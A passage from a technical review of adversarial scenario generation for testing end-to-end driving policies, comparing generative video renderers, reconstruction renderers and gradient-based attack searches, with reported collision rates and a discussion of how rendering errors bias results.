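The ability to finish a route was most of what carried over to HUGSIM. Openpilot often stalled and completed 21.7% of its routes on average, against 53.5% for Lao Siji. Lao Siji's non-collision score was lower, at 0.771 against 0.819 for Openpilot, partly because a stopped car rarely hits anything. The published HUGSIM score for Lao Siji combines all 436 scenarios, from replayed traffic to the most aggressive attackers. Without separate results for the hard and extreme levels, it is unclear whether training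 in AlpaSim made the policy any better at avoiding attacking cars.

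## What changes when a generative video model draws the attack?

A fitted renderer rebuilds one street from its recording. A generative video model learns from many recordings what streets and cars usually look like, then produces a new video to match a layout. A tester can place a car anywhere in the layout and turn it to an angle that no camera recorded. The model also generates shadows and matching light, which reconstruction systems have to add separately. However, nothing forces the generated car to be exactly the right size or to look the same in two cameras.

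### Painting a clip from noise

Most of these models work by diffusion. In the version that Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, use for their model CompoSIA, an encoder first compresses a real clip into a grid of numbers, z₀. The software then blends the grid with random noise ε:

z = s z₀ + (1 − s) ε

Here s is the share of the real clip in the blend. The network receives z and learns to predict v = z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clip. To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise (s = 0), takes a small step in the direction the network predicts, and repeats this until s reaches 1. A decoder then turns the final z into frames.

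Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8 in the real clip and −0.4 in the noise. At s = 0.25 the blend is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The correct direction is 1.2, and following it for the remaining 0.75 adds 0.9, which brings the number back to 0.8. In practice, many different clips could produce the same noisy blend, so the network's early predictions are averages over them, which is why the software takes many small steps.

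Without further input, the model would generate an arbitrary plausible street, so CompoSIA controls what appears with three kinds of condition. It projects every vehicle's 3D box into the camera image, draws it as a wireframe, and compresses the wireframe with the same encoder. It keeps the background of the first frame free of noise so that the clip continues from a real view. It also supplies the ego vehicle's motion, both as the change between frames and as a complete camera path. To give a vehicle a particular look, CompoSIA pastes one photograph of it into its box in every frame while the clip is still mostly noise, and the network redraws the vehicle in the right pose.

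If all the boxes slide backwards, the ego vehicle is probably moving forwards, so a network could learn to infer the ego motion from the boxes and ignore the motion input. Zhan and colleagues therefore always supply the ego motion during training when they supply boxes. When they withheld it from the finished model, the camera's movement became unstable even though the boxes were correct.

Other models also take a bird's-eye-view map of the road. One is MagicDriveDiT, later renamed MagicDrive-V2, which generates video for all six nuScenes cameras. The tester attacks by editing the boxes, as with a fitted scene, and then has the model generate the clip again.

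### What a box doesn't guarantee

In a fitted scene, a car moves exactly with its box, and all camera views are drawn from the same points. In a video model, the wireframe only influences the network, so the generated car may sit slightly beside its box or have a different roofline in the side camera than in the front one. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) chose reconstruction for *CriticalScenes* partly for this reason. They argue that precisely controlling the geometry and timing of individual vehicles remains difficult in generative models, which can also add things that shouldn't be there.

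A small offset between a generated car and its box can change a test result, because the scoring software uses the boxes and the policy receives only the pixels. If the car appears half a metre to the left of its box, the policy may leave a safe gap in the image and still hit the box.

The generated video also follows the ego vehicle's requested motion only approximately. Zhan and colleagues estimated the camera's path from generated videos and compared it with the path they had requested. When MagicDrive-V2 followed the recorded motion, its rotation error was 0.76 and its translation error 13.66 on the paper's scales. When they requested a lane change, a stop or an acceleration instead, the errors rose to 2.21 and 22.86. CompoSIA was more accurate, but its errors grew by similar factors. Testing a policy that swerves or brakes to escape an attack would require the video model to render these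 kinds of motion.

Long generated videos become less consistent as they go on. A model generates a limited number of frames at once, so the software makes longer videos by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. Any mistake in that frame carries over into the new clip.

The starting noise matters too. With the conditions fixed, the noise alone determines the video, as Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, point out. The resimulation function therefore has a fourth input:

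x_adv = f(x, τ_adv, τ_ego, ε)

The model can draw a sharp silver hatchback with one noise sample and a smudged grey one with another, even when both trajectories stay the same. If a policy crashes with only one of several samples, the image is more likely to be the cause than the manoeuvre.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several models whose developers claim the models can predict what would have happened if someone had driven differently. For two of them, Vista and Drive-WM, the evidence includes videos of unusual manoeuvres. These videos show that a model can generate a different outcome, but not that the outcome is correct.

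### Challenger's search for near misses

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) use MagicDriveDiT to attack four camera-based policies. They start with the boxes and road map of a nuScenes validation scene and choose as the attacker a background vehicle that comes close to the ego vehicle. All other road users keep their recorded motion. At regular intervals, the software plans the next stretch of the attacker's trajectory.

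1. **Sample.** A small diffusion model, trained on human driving from the nuPlan dataset, turns noise into a batch of candidate paths.
2. **Simulate.** An LQR controller and a bicycle model drive the vehicle along each path, which removes motions that a car couldn't make.
3. **Score.** A formula rates the simulated paths.
4. **Resample.** The software copies well-rated paths more often than others, adds some noise to the copies, and has the diffusion model clean them up. This produces variations, which go back to step 2.

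After five rounds, the best path becomes the plan. The score, where lower is better, is:

S = 5D + 10K + A

D grows with the time the vehicle spends off the road, and K grows with the number of time steps in which it touches anything. A measures the vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle, scaled so that the closest candidate in the batch gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The chance of copying a path is proportional to exp(−S).

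Suppose the first candidate path passes close to the ego vehicle and scores 0.1, while the second stays farther away and scores 0.9. The third passes closest of all but clips a parked van for one time step, which adds about 9 to its score. The software picks the first path about 69% of the time, the second about 31%, and the third almost never, so the search moves towards near misses.

Xu and colleagues exclude collisions from their scenes for three reasons. Their simulator can't model what happens after an impact, a crash might leave the ego vehicle with no safe path, and MagicDriveDiT learned only from scenes without crashes, so it can't render one realistically. They discard any scene in which the attacking vehicle hits something or the ego vehicle's recorded path would no longer be safe, so at least one safe path always exists, as in AdvSim.

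Like HUGSIM's planner, the search never runs the driving policy, so it may miss weaknesses specific to one policy. It still finds some difficult situations. In a test on 20 scenes, UniAD failed in 6.17% of samples with the full method, 3.49% without the repeated rounds and 0.13% without the scoring. A typical 240-frame scene took about 14 minutes on a server with four graphics cards, almost half of it spent on painting.

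### The attack measured against re-rendered video

The finished dataset has 156 attacked scenes with 6,115 samples, each a moment at which a policy makes a three-second plan. Xu and colleagues also passed the 150 original validation scenes through MagicDriveDiT without changing any trajectory. This re-rendered control measures how much the rendering alone affects a policy.

They tested UniAD, VAD and two newer policies. SparseDrive replaces the dense bird's-eye-view grid with a sparse description of the scene, and DiffusionDrive generates its plans by diffusion. The table gives the average collision rate over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The last two columns show the attacked rate divided by each of the other rates.

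| Policy | Original | Re-rendered | Attacked | Attacked ÷ original | Attacked ÷ re-rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 27 | 19 |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 14 | 12 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 17 | 10 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 10 | 7 |

The paper's headline increases use the original videos as the baseline. The re-rendered videos are a fairer baseline because they share the attacked videos' generated look. Against them, the increase falls from 27-fold to 19-fold for VAD and from 17-fold to 10-fold for DiffusionDrive, but it remains large for all four policies.

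Re-rendering alone raised the collision rate by between 10% (UniAD) and 65% (DiffusionDrive). These relative increases are based on few collisions. DiffusionDrive's rate corresponds to about six collisions in 6,019 samples with the original videos and ten with the re-rendered ones.

The control covers ordinary scenes, in which most vehicles keep their distance, so it may understate the harm from errors in drawing a close attacking vehicle. Xu and colleagues measured a small decline in how consistently vehicles look from frame to frame, from a score of 0.835 in the original videos to 0.817 in the re-rendered ones and 0.809 in the attacked ones. They also chose the attacked scenes by how close the attacking vehicle came, so these scenes may have been busier than the average control scene even without the attack. Re-rendering the same 156 scenes without the attack would have removed that difference.

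All these tests are open loop, so the ego vehicle never acts on a plan and the policy can't correct one. This matters least for VAD, because its plans hit something within the first second in 4.46% of attacked samples, about half its three-second rate of 9.08%. DiffusionDrive's rate is 0.07% within one second and 3.65% within three, so most of its predicted collisions are far enough ahead that replanning might have prevented them.

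Two of the failures that Xu and colleagues describe involve wrong forecasts. In one, UniAD predicts that a car in the right-hand lane will turn right, so it doesn't yield, and the car overtakes it. Xu and colleagues suspect that cars in that position usually turned right in the training data. In the other, UniAD predicts that a car will go straight, but the car cuts in from the left.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer by taking the scenes in which one policy's plan collided at least once and running the other three policies on them. A substantial share of these scenes also caused the other policies to fail, which they read as a sign of shared weaknesses. But a scene has about 39 samples, and a collision in any one of them counts as a failure. All four policies also received the same generated frames, so a badly rendered car could have misled several of them at once.

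Zhan and colleagues ran a similar control for CompoSIA in open loop with Epona, a planner that also predicts video. Epona's average collision rate was 0.35% on the original data and 0.59% on generated copies. Editing the other vehicles' layout and motion raised the rate to 2.89%, about eight times the rate on the original data but only about five times the rate on the copies. Replacing vehicles' appearance while leaving every trajectory unchanged raised the rate from 0.59% to 0.75%. This increase is small next to the effect of new trajectories, but it shows that a generated vehicle's appearance can affect the result.

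### SafeMVDrive turns a collision into an escape

Challenger steers its search away from collisions. *SafeMVDrive* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from HUGSIM's) first plans a collision and then lets the ego vehicle avoid it.

A vision-language model chooses the attacking vehicle from camera images in which every vehicle within 25 m has a numbered box. This is meant to avoid mistakes such as choosing a nearby bus that a barrier separates from the ego vehicle. To get training examples, Zhou and colleagues had a traffic simulator try to steer each candidate into the ego vehicle and recorded which ones hit it without leaving the road or hitting something else first.

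On 250 validation scenes, 75.0% of the model's choices were correct by this standard, compared with 52.8% for a rule that picks the closest vehicle. The rule had higher recall (86.1% against 67.5%), but the model had a higher F1 score (0.710 against 0.654). The simulator that supplied the correct answers uses maps and boxes instead of images. If a barrier is missing from the map, the simulator may label the bus behind it as a good attacker, so these scores can't fully measure the benefit of looking at the images.

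A diffusion model of traffic generates the trajectories, and a loss function steers it during generation. In the first stage, the loss pulls the attacking vehicle towards the ego vehicle until they collide. The pull then stops, because otherwise the attacking vehicle would stay unrealistically stuck to the ego vehicle. In the second stage, the simulation restarts from the same moment. The attacking vehicle repeats its path, and the ego vehicle gets a new one meant to avoid collisions and stay on the road. The software keeps only the scenes in which the escape succeeds.

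A video model, UniMLVG, then generates the video from the boxes, a road map, the camera positions, the first frames and a short text about the weather and time of day. It produces 19 frames at a time, so a nine-second video at 12 frames per second takes about six rounds. The finished dataset has 41 scenes.

Zhou and colleagues ran UniAD in open loop on three versions of these videos. UniMLVG generated all three, so even the control, which keeps the recorded trajectories, is re-rendered. Twenty-two viewers compared the versions side by side, and each version's realism score is the share of its comparisons that it won, with ties counting as half a win.

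| Trajectories | Average collision rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.4% | 0.633 |
| Collision, simpler choice of attacker | 26.7% | 0.207 |
| SafeMVDrive | 20.2% | 0.560 |

The viewers' scores support the decision to avoid generating video of crashes. In a separate comparison with the same choice of attacker, viewers scored realism at 0.330 when the videos ended in a collision and 0.569 when the ego vehicle escaped. FID, a standard automatic measure of image quality, differed little between the two (22.2 and 20.6, where lower is better), so a tester who relied on it would have missed most of the loss of realism.

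The rise from 0.4% to 20.2% is much steeper than in Challenger, but some of the collisions may come from the ego vehicle's own motion rather than from the attacking vehicle. In SafeMVDrive's videos, the ego vehicle is swerving or braking hard, so UniAD has to start planning in the middle of a manoeuvre that it didn't produce and that was rare in its training data. A control in which the ego vehicle makes the same swerve on an empty road would help to separate the two causes.

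Generative video models have trouble with crashes because of their training data. Seo and colleagues show this with Vista, a driving model that predicts 25 front-camera frames from the ego vehicle's planned waypoints. Vista generates the other vehicles' behavior, and the researchers search for starting noise that leads to a dangerous outcome. The search adjusts the noise to make a vision-language model more likely to output "yes" when asked whether the video shows a collision. Vista's noise is a vector of 921,600 numbers, and the search keeps its length near √921,600 = 960, where the length of ordinary random noise almost always lies, because unusual noise produces broken videos.

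The original Vista had not been trained on collisions and couldn't depict one, even when the search pushed it towards one. The same method worked after Vista was trained further on dashcam footage of crashes. Seo and colleagues warn that a steered video is plausible only relative to what the model has learned, which may differ from real physics. Each video also takes several minutes to generate. A further drawback for trajectory tests is that the tester asks for an event, such as a collision, but doesn't control the path that leads to it.

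### Attacks aimed at one policy

The strongest results with attacks rendered by a generative video model come from Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They search for attacks using a lightweight copy of the target policy's planner that takes bounding boxes as input instead of images, and render only the 50 attacks they keep for each policy. Rendering one scene with MagicDrive-V2 takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. They reject an attack unless the tested car could react one second late and still have a path that clears the attacking vehicle by 4 m.

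SparseDrive collided with the attacking vehicle in 32 of 50 generated scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. Challenger's rates of 1 to 2% are per sample, not per scene, so they aren't directly comparable with these results. Even so, collisions in more than half the scenes suggest that targeting a specific policy makes an attack much more effective.

Seyam and colleagues then trained each policy further on its 50 scenes, with the escape path as the correct answer, and tested it in closed loop on NeuroNCAP. For comparison, they did the same with 50 scenes from Challenger's method and 50 scenes with scripted attackers.

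| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, Challenger | DiffusionDrive, Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.00% | 1.67% |
| Scripted attackers | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.91% | 0.78% |
| Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.87% | 0.63% |
| Aimed at the policy | 12.2% | 19.2% | 0.86% | 1.02% |

DiffusionDrive's results are the clearest reason for caution about open-loop attacks. Training it on scenes like Challenger's cut its collision rate on Challenger by more than half, but it still crashed about as often as before in closed-loop driving. One likely reason is that the path treated as correct in those scenes is the recorded one, which passes the attacking vehicle without reacting to it. The policy can learn to copy that path without learning to avoid the vehicle.

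The experiment also provides some evidence that policies can learn more from generated attacks than how to handle the generator's image errors. The extra training used images from MagicDrive-V2, a diffusion model, while NeuroNCAP renders its images with a radiance field. A policy that had only adapted to MagicDrive-V2's flaws would probably not have avoided more collisions in NeuroNCAP. The training also left the networks' perception unchanged, so the improvement came from planning.

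### Repairing a reconstruction inside the loop

Closed-loop testing is harder for a video model because the tester can't do what Xu and colleagues do with MagicDriveDiT and give it the camera positions for a whole clip in advance. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a real-time video model for driving simulation, states that each step may depend only on past frames and the current ego motion, while the tester can still edit roads, vehicles and traffic lights. NVIDIA's OmniDreams and *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) both use a generative renderer in closed loop, the latter for adversarial tests.

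*Gen-NCAP*, published in July 2026 by Li, Wang and colleagues (a different team from DecoupleGS's), reconstructs the street with Gaussian splatting, so the geometry stays fixed, and uses a video diffusion model only to repair the rendered frames. To create the attacking vehicle, one network turns a text prompt into a picture and another turns the picture into a 3D object. GPT-4o sets the vehicle's size and generates its trajectory from the camera images and a list of nearby bounding boxes.

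At each step, the repair model takes the past frames and the new one and passes a cleaned version of the new frame to the policy. Li and colleagues trained it on pairs of good and damaged video. Some damaged videos showed generated cars pasted over the real ones, and others came from reconstructions that the team had stopped fitting too early.

Using past frames keeps the video steadier. Difix, an existing tool, improved individual frames (FID fell from 78.0 to 52.6) but made the video as a whole worse (FVD, the corresponding video measure, rose from 952 to 1,113). Li and colleagues' model improved both, lowering FID to 48.5 and FVD to 817.

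The benchmark has 300 interactive scenarios of eight types, built from 47 nuScenes clips. These are the closed-loop collision rates for the average and for four types that follow Euro NCAP's car-to-car tests:

| Policy | All | Stationary car | Slower car | Braking car | Head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 86.3% | 72.2% | 88.8% | 64.0% | 88.5% |
| VAD | 85.3% | 77.7% | 94.4% | 76.0% | 94.2% |
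| SparseDrive | 87.6% | 80.5% | 94.4% | 68.0% | 94.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 85.0% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 64.0% | 80.0% |

The best and worst average collision rates differ by only eight scenarios out of 300, so they barely separate the policies. Li and colleagues add a score that gives 100 points for avoiding a collision and 100 / (1 + k s v) otherwise, where k depends on the type of object, s is its size and v is the ego vehicle's speed at impact. VAD scores highest, at 39.4, and SparseDrive lowest, at 26.0.

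It is hard to tell how much of these failure rates is due to the policies. Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive hit the stationary car in only 6.8% of its NeuroNCAP runs, compared with 75.0% in Gen-NCAP. The two benchmarks differ in distances, speeds and images, and any of these could explain the gap. Some of Gen-NCAP's crashes may also be unavoidable, since GPT-4o's trajectories don't pass through a filter like AdvSim's, which guarantees that a safe path exists.

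Li and colleagues ran an open-loop control. UniAD's average error three seconds ahead was 1.16 m on original images, 1.22 m on Gen-NCAP's and 1.24 m on NeuroNCAP's. For VAD, the errors were 1.01, 1.03 and 1.16 m. Gen-NCAP's repaired images therefore changed the plans' average accuracy very little. But individual plans could still have changed more, and the control doesn't cover the generated vehicles that the policies crashed into.

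Theocharous and colleagues also combine splatting with a repair model, but they reuse recorded vehicles as attackers. They divide the viewing directions around each vehicle into eight sectors and prefer vehicles that the cameras recorded from the sectors the new trajectory will show, so the repair model has less to fill in. In the resulting videos, the attacking vehicle was detectable in more than 95% of the unobstructed views at distances between 5 and 35 m.

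Extra training on 100 of these scenarios lowered SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD improved only modestly. Theocharous and colleagues chose the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed loop, which came after the second of five training rounds, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Before the extra training, SparseDrive's collision rate was also almost twice the 28.0% that Seyam and colleagues measured for the same policy on the same benchmark, so a collision rate from one study is a poor baseline for another.

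## How should the search for an attack use the renderer?

The attacks described so far differ in when they run the renderer. A tester can render every candidate trajectory and show it to the policy, as AdvSim does with lidar. HUGSIM and Challenger score candidates on the vehicles' positions alone and render only the path they choose. A tester could also pass gradients from the policy's loss back through a differentiable renderer to find which change to the scene would do the most harm.

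### Rendering every candidate

When the search renders every candidate trajectory, it can score each one by how the policy responds to the images. It can then favour a path that hides the attacking vehicle behind a parked van until the last second, or one that puts a dark car against a dark background, where the detector misses it. It can also find failures of forecasting and planning, and the tester needs no access to the policy's internals.

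The drawback is cost. Suppose the search tries 100 trajectories for one scenario. Each run lasts six seconds, and the policy receives images from six cameras ten times a second, which makes 360 images per run and 36,000 for the search. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhou and colleagues measured 2.61 frames per second for NeuRAD, a radiance field, and 89.15 for HUGSIM's splatting renderer. If each frame is one camera image and all cameras render equally fast, rendering takes this long:

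| Renderer | Winner only | All 100 candidates | All candidates, 400 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRAD | 2.3 minutes | 3.8 hours | 1,533 hours |
| HUGSIM | 4 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 45 hours |

For a benchmark of HUGSIM's size, that is 64 days on one card with the radiance field and less than two with splatting.

The figures depend on the scene, the image size and the hardware. Zhou and colleagues measured 66.5 frames per second for Street Gaussians, about half of what its developers reported. *Real2Sim* (2026), a newer splatting framework, lists about 28.6 frames per second on two Waymo sequences, which would make the 100-candidate search take 21 minutes. The table also leaves out the policy's computing time. If the policy takes a quarter of a second per plan, 100 runs of 60 plans take 25 minutes, so with HUGSIM's renderer the policy would take longer than the rendering.

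Generative video is still far too slow to render every candidate in a search. Seyam and colleagues measured 1.4 GPU-hours per clip for MagicDrive-V2, so 100 candidates would take 140 GPU-hours. They estimate that building their 50 attack scenes this way would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours per policy. Their search on positions took about 30 GPU-hours, plus 70 to render the scenes it kept.

### Scoring positions and rendering the winner

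A search over positions can be crude or quite specific to one policy. HUGSIM's planner and Challenger's formula do not account for how the tested policy would react, whereas Seyam and colleagues' search does so by using a copy of the policy's planner.

Seyam and colleagues make the copy by freezing the policy's own planning network and putting a small adapter in front of it. The adapter turns a list of boxes, lanes and the ego vehicle's state into the features the planner normally gets from the cameras. It has 0.83 million parameters, while the full policies have 86 and 92 million, and is trained to reproduce both the features and the resulting plans. The search then adjusts the attacking vehicle's steering and acceleration by following gradients through the copy, without images. To avoid finding the same attack repeatedly, it sorts attacks into a grid by approach angle and timing and keeps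 the closest one in each cell.

On ordinary nuScenes scenes, when SparseDrive's copy predicted a collision, the real policy also collided 60% of the time. For DiffusionDrive's copy, the figure was 67%. Only about 1.5% of all plans collide, so the copies are far better than chance. But SparseDrive's copy missed 43% of the real collisions, and DiffusionDrive's missed 46%. These percentages come from only about 70 to 80 real collisions per policy, none of them in attacked scenes.

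The attacks were specific to their targets. Training DiffusionDrive on scenes aimed at it lowered its NeuroNCAP collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, while training it on scenes aimed at SparseDrive lowered the rate by only 6.7 points. A search can therefore exploit one planner's weaknesses without rendering anything.

However, it can't target failures caused by occlusion or missed detection. The copy receives every vehicle's exact box, even for vehicles behind a van, so hiding the attacking vehicle doesn't raise a path's score. The highest-scoring path may still make that vehicle hard to detect once the software renders it, but only by chance.

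Seyam and colleagues argue that this loses little, because the policy had detected the attacking vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's NeuroNCAP collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's. They counted a vehicle as detected if the policy found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. Raising that fraction from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered DiffusionDrive's figure from 97.8% to 89.3%, so the exact cut-off matters little. The scenarios are a bigger limitation, because NeuroNCAP's scenes contain no other traffic that could hide the attacking vehicle. The result shows that planning is the main weakness when the danger is in view, but it does not show how often a policy would miss a vehicle that a search had deliberately hidden.

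A position-based search could look for occlusion, at least behind other vehicles, if the tester drew lines from the ego vehicle's cameras to each box and deleted the boxes that others block. This simple geometry wouldn't help with glare, poor contrast or an odd viewing angle.

Another compromise is to score many candidates using only positions, then render a shortlist to test on the real policy. With 20 candidates on the shortlist, the example above needs 7,200 images, which take 46 minutes to render with NeuRAD or 81 seconds with HUGSIM. The shortlist should include some candidates chosen at random or because the attacker is hidden from view, since the candidates that score highest on positions alone would mostly be attacks in plain view.

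### Gradients through the renderer

A trial-and-error search gets one score from each run. Computing the gradient also shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that score, which helps a lot when there are millions of parameters.

Write s_t for the ego vehicle's state at step t and τ for the attacking vehicle's trajectory. The renderer f produces an image I_t = f(s_t, τ), the policy π turns it into a command u_t = π(I_t), and the vehicle model k gives the next state, s_{t+1} = k(s_t, u_t). The gradient of the loss is:

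dℒ/dτ = ∂ℒ/∂τ + Σ_t (∂ℒ/∂s_t)(ds_t/dτ)

The term ∂ℒ/∂τ is the direct effect: moving the attacking vehicle changes its distance from the ego vehicle even if the ego vehicle drives exactly as before. The sum is the indirect effect, in which the move changes the images and so changes how the ego vehicle drives. The chain rule gives it step by step:

ds_{t+1}/dτ = [∂k/∂s + (∂k/∂u)(∂π/∂I)(∂f/∂s)] ds_t/dτ + (∂k/∂u)(∂π/∂I)(∂f/∂τ)

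The last product describes how a change in the trajectory alters the image, and how that alters the steering through the policy. The bracket accounts for the effects of earlier steps, including the change in the camera's viewpoint when the ego vehicle is displaced.

In principle, this gradient could guide a search towards a path that makes the attacking vehicle hard to detect, but gradients with respect to a vehicle's position are hard to use, partly because of the edges of objects. Suppose a dark car with brightness 0.1 covers half of a pixel, and a wall with brightness 0.9 fills the rest. The pixel's brightness is 0.5. If the car moves a tenth of a pixel further across, the brightness falls to 0.42, so the true derivative is −0.8 per pixel width. But when a renderer samples points within the pixel, each point is either car or wall, and its colour doesn't change with a tiny movement, so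 automatic differentiation averages zeros. *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) traces this failure to the silhouettes of objects and the places where one surface hides another. *Pix2Vex* (2019) describes a similar problem with depth in renderers that draw triangles, where the colour jumps when one surface passes in front of another and the derivative is zero everywhere else.

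Radiance fields and Gaussians have soft edges, so the derivative exists but is large only in a narrow band. If the band is 2 pixels wide and the search samples 20 random positions across 100 pixels, there is a 67% chance that all of them miss it. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) finds the same problem in simulated physics, where, with few samples, a steep but continuous change can mislead a gradient estimate almost as badly as a jump. Estimates that use only the scores of random variations don't have this bias but are often noisier. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, propose a test that switches between the two kinds of estimate where the loss is not smooth. They report good results on control problems, which don't include rendered driving.

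Long runs make this problem worse because the gradient is multiplied by the bracketed term at every step. If that term magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.2 per step, 60 steps magnify it about 56,000 times. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) measured this kind of exponential growth in the variance of gradients from physics simulations.

The policy also has to be differentiable, and many driving systems contain steps that aren't, such as choosing the best of several plans. Seyam and colleagues had to replace that choice with a differentiable approximation in their copy of DiffusionDrive.

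One way around these problems is to ignore the indirect effect. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (*KING*, 2022) tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. KING runs the real policy in closed loop on every candidate, but passes gradients only through the vehicles' motion. The first policy they attacked takes a map-like grid as input, which a differentiable program can draw, so they could also compute the full gradient. Each method had 180 seconds of computing per route, on 80 routes with one, two or four attacking vehicles.

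| Method | Searches that found a collision | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect only | 82.5% | 1.90 s |
| Direct and indirect effects | 75.8% | 3.27 s |
| CMA-ES, the best search without gradients | 68.3% | 1.40 s |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 s |

The full gradient performed worse partly because it was slower, so the result doesn't show that its directions were worse. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect effect matters more when a policy is harder to attack. They also used the direct method on TransFuser, which takes camera and lidar data from CARLA, whose renderer is not differentiable. The method found collisions in at least 80% of the scenarios with four attacking vehicles, although their rule-based driver could find no escape in around 20% of scenarios.

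KING is a good option when the renderer is fast, since every run includes the policy's real reaction to its sensor data. But its gradient mostly moves the adversary closer to the ego vehicle and has no information about how to keep the adversary hidden, so KING finds perception failures only by chance.

### Optimising colours instead of paths

*Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) passes gradients through a neural renderer to attack a camera-based policy. It optimises the colours of inserted stationary objects, so the attack works through appearance rather than motion.

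They fitted a radiance field to 1,800 images of a three-way junction in CARLA and inserted two small cars and three fire hydrants, each with its own radiance field. The search could change the colour at every point of an object's grid, which for a hydrant meant about 5 million numbers. According to the main text, the CARLA attacks also adjusted the objects' positions, but the appendix lists only colours among the optimised parameters and treats positions in a separate experiment. The policy was their own network, which steers while the car moves at a fixed speed. They trained it on 120,000 CARLA images and 60,000 from the radiance field, so that the look of the radiance field's images alone wouldn't make it fail.

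The attack maximises the ego vehicle's total distance from the lane centre over a run. Each iteration drives the whole route, then works backwards through it to get the gradient. The adjoint method carries only three numbers back from each step to the one before, whereas ordinary software would store every intermediate rendering result and run out of memory on long routes. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues left out ∂f/∂s, the effect of the ego vehicle's own position on the image, because including it made the loss too jagged to be useful.

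They ran 50 iterations and compared the result with the best of 50 random colourings. They then put the coloured objects into CARLA itself, without further optimisation. The table shows the total deviation from the lane centre.

| Route | No attack | Random, radiance field | Gradient, radiance field | Random, CARLA | Gradient, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 1,132 | 2,347 | 1,193 | 1,702 |
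| Right | 1,315 | 2,084 | 4,105 | 1,476 | 2,101 |
| Left | 1,448 | 1,460 | 4,125 | 1,158 | 2,240 |

Gradient-based search clearly beat random search. The attacks still worked in CARLA, but they added only between 28% and 45% as much deviation there as in the radiance field. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues think visual flaws in the radiance field probably explain the loss.

A repeat of the experiment used a small radio-controlled car on an indoor track, with a flat pattern at one corner. The car's total deviation was 48 without an attack, 157 with the pattern in the radiance field, and 248 when software pasted the pattern into the live camera feed. The effect was much weaker when a real monitor displayed the pattern, which was the only test in which a camera photographed the attack. Deviation then averaged 76, with a standard deviation of 48, and the car left the track only occasionally.

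Retraining the CARLA policy on the attacks brought its deviation back close to normal, at 1,250, 1,307 and 1,419 on the three routes.

The experiment that optimised object positions is the closest to a trajectory attack. The loss was "extremely non-smooth" as an object moved, so the search started from five random placements and took ten gradient steps from each. In the radiance field, this beat purely random search by only 3% to 9%, whereas using gradients to optimise colours alone had roughly doubled or tripled the deviation that random search achieved. Some of the difference arises because the policy in the placement experiment had already trained on earlier attacks, but the result fits the general problem with gradients for position. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) has since connected a differentiable renderer to a photorealistic simulator, also for attacks that use 3D objects.

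### How a search selects for rendering errors

A search that looks at rendered images maximises the sum of two things:

ℒ_rendered(τ) = ℒ_real(τ) + e(τ)

Here ℒ_real is the loss the policy would have with real sensor data, and e is the change the renderer causes. Even if e averages zero over all trajectories, its average is probably positive for the trajectory the search selects, because a large positive e makes a trajectory more likely to be selected.

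Suppose a search renders 10,000 candidates, all of them close approaches. In 1% of them, the policy would fail on a real road. In another 5%, the policy would cope on a real road but fails in the test because of a rendering artifact. The search reports 100 true failures and 500 false ones, so five in six reports are false. Rendering 100,000 candidates would give more failures but the same proportion of false ones. An optimiser could easily make the proportion worse, because it concentrates on whatever region has produced high scores so far. If 20% of candidates in that region fail only because of an artifact and the rate of true failures stays at 1%, about 95% of the reports are false.

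The same renderer leads to a smaller share of false reports when it is used only after a search on positions, because that search can't exploit the renderer's flaws. Suppose half of the search's winners expose a true failure and another 5% trigger an artifact. Out of 100 rendered winners, the tester gets 50 true failures and 5 false ones, so only one report in 11 is false. This is a strong reason to search on positions first, in addition to the saving in computing time.

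It gives only partial protection, because a search on positions still favours close approaches. Zhou and colleagues say that HUGSIM renders poorly when views are very close to objects or far from the recorded ones. The 5% could therefore be too low for the trajectories the search selects.

Searching with gradients through the renderer is riskiest, because they identify pixel changes that would hurt the policy, whether or not a real camera could record them. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues had to store the objects' colours in coarser grids to prevent fine-grained rendering errors. Even so, more than half of the deviation added by the attack disappeared in CARLA.

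### Keeping to views that the renderer supports

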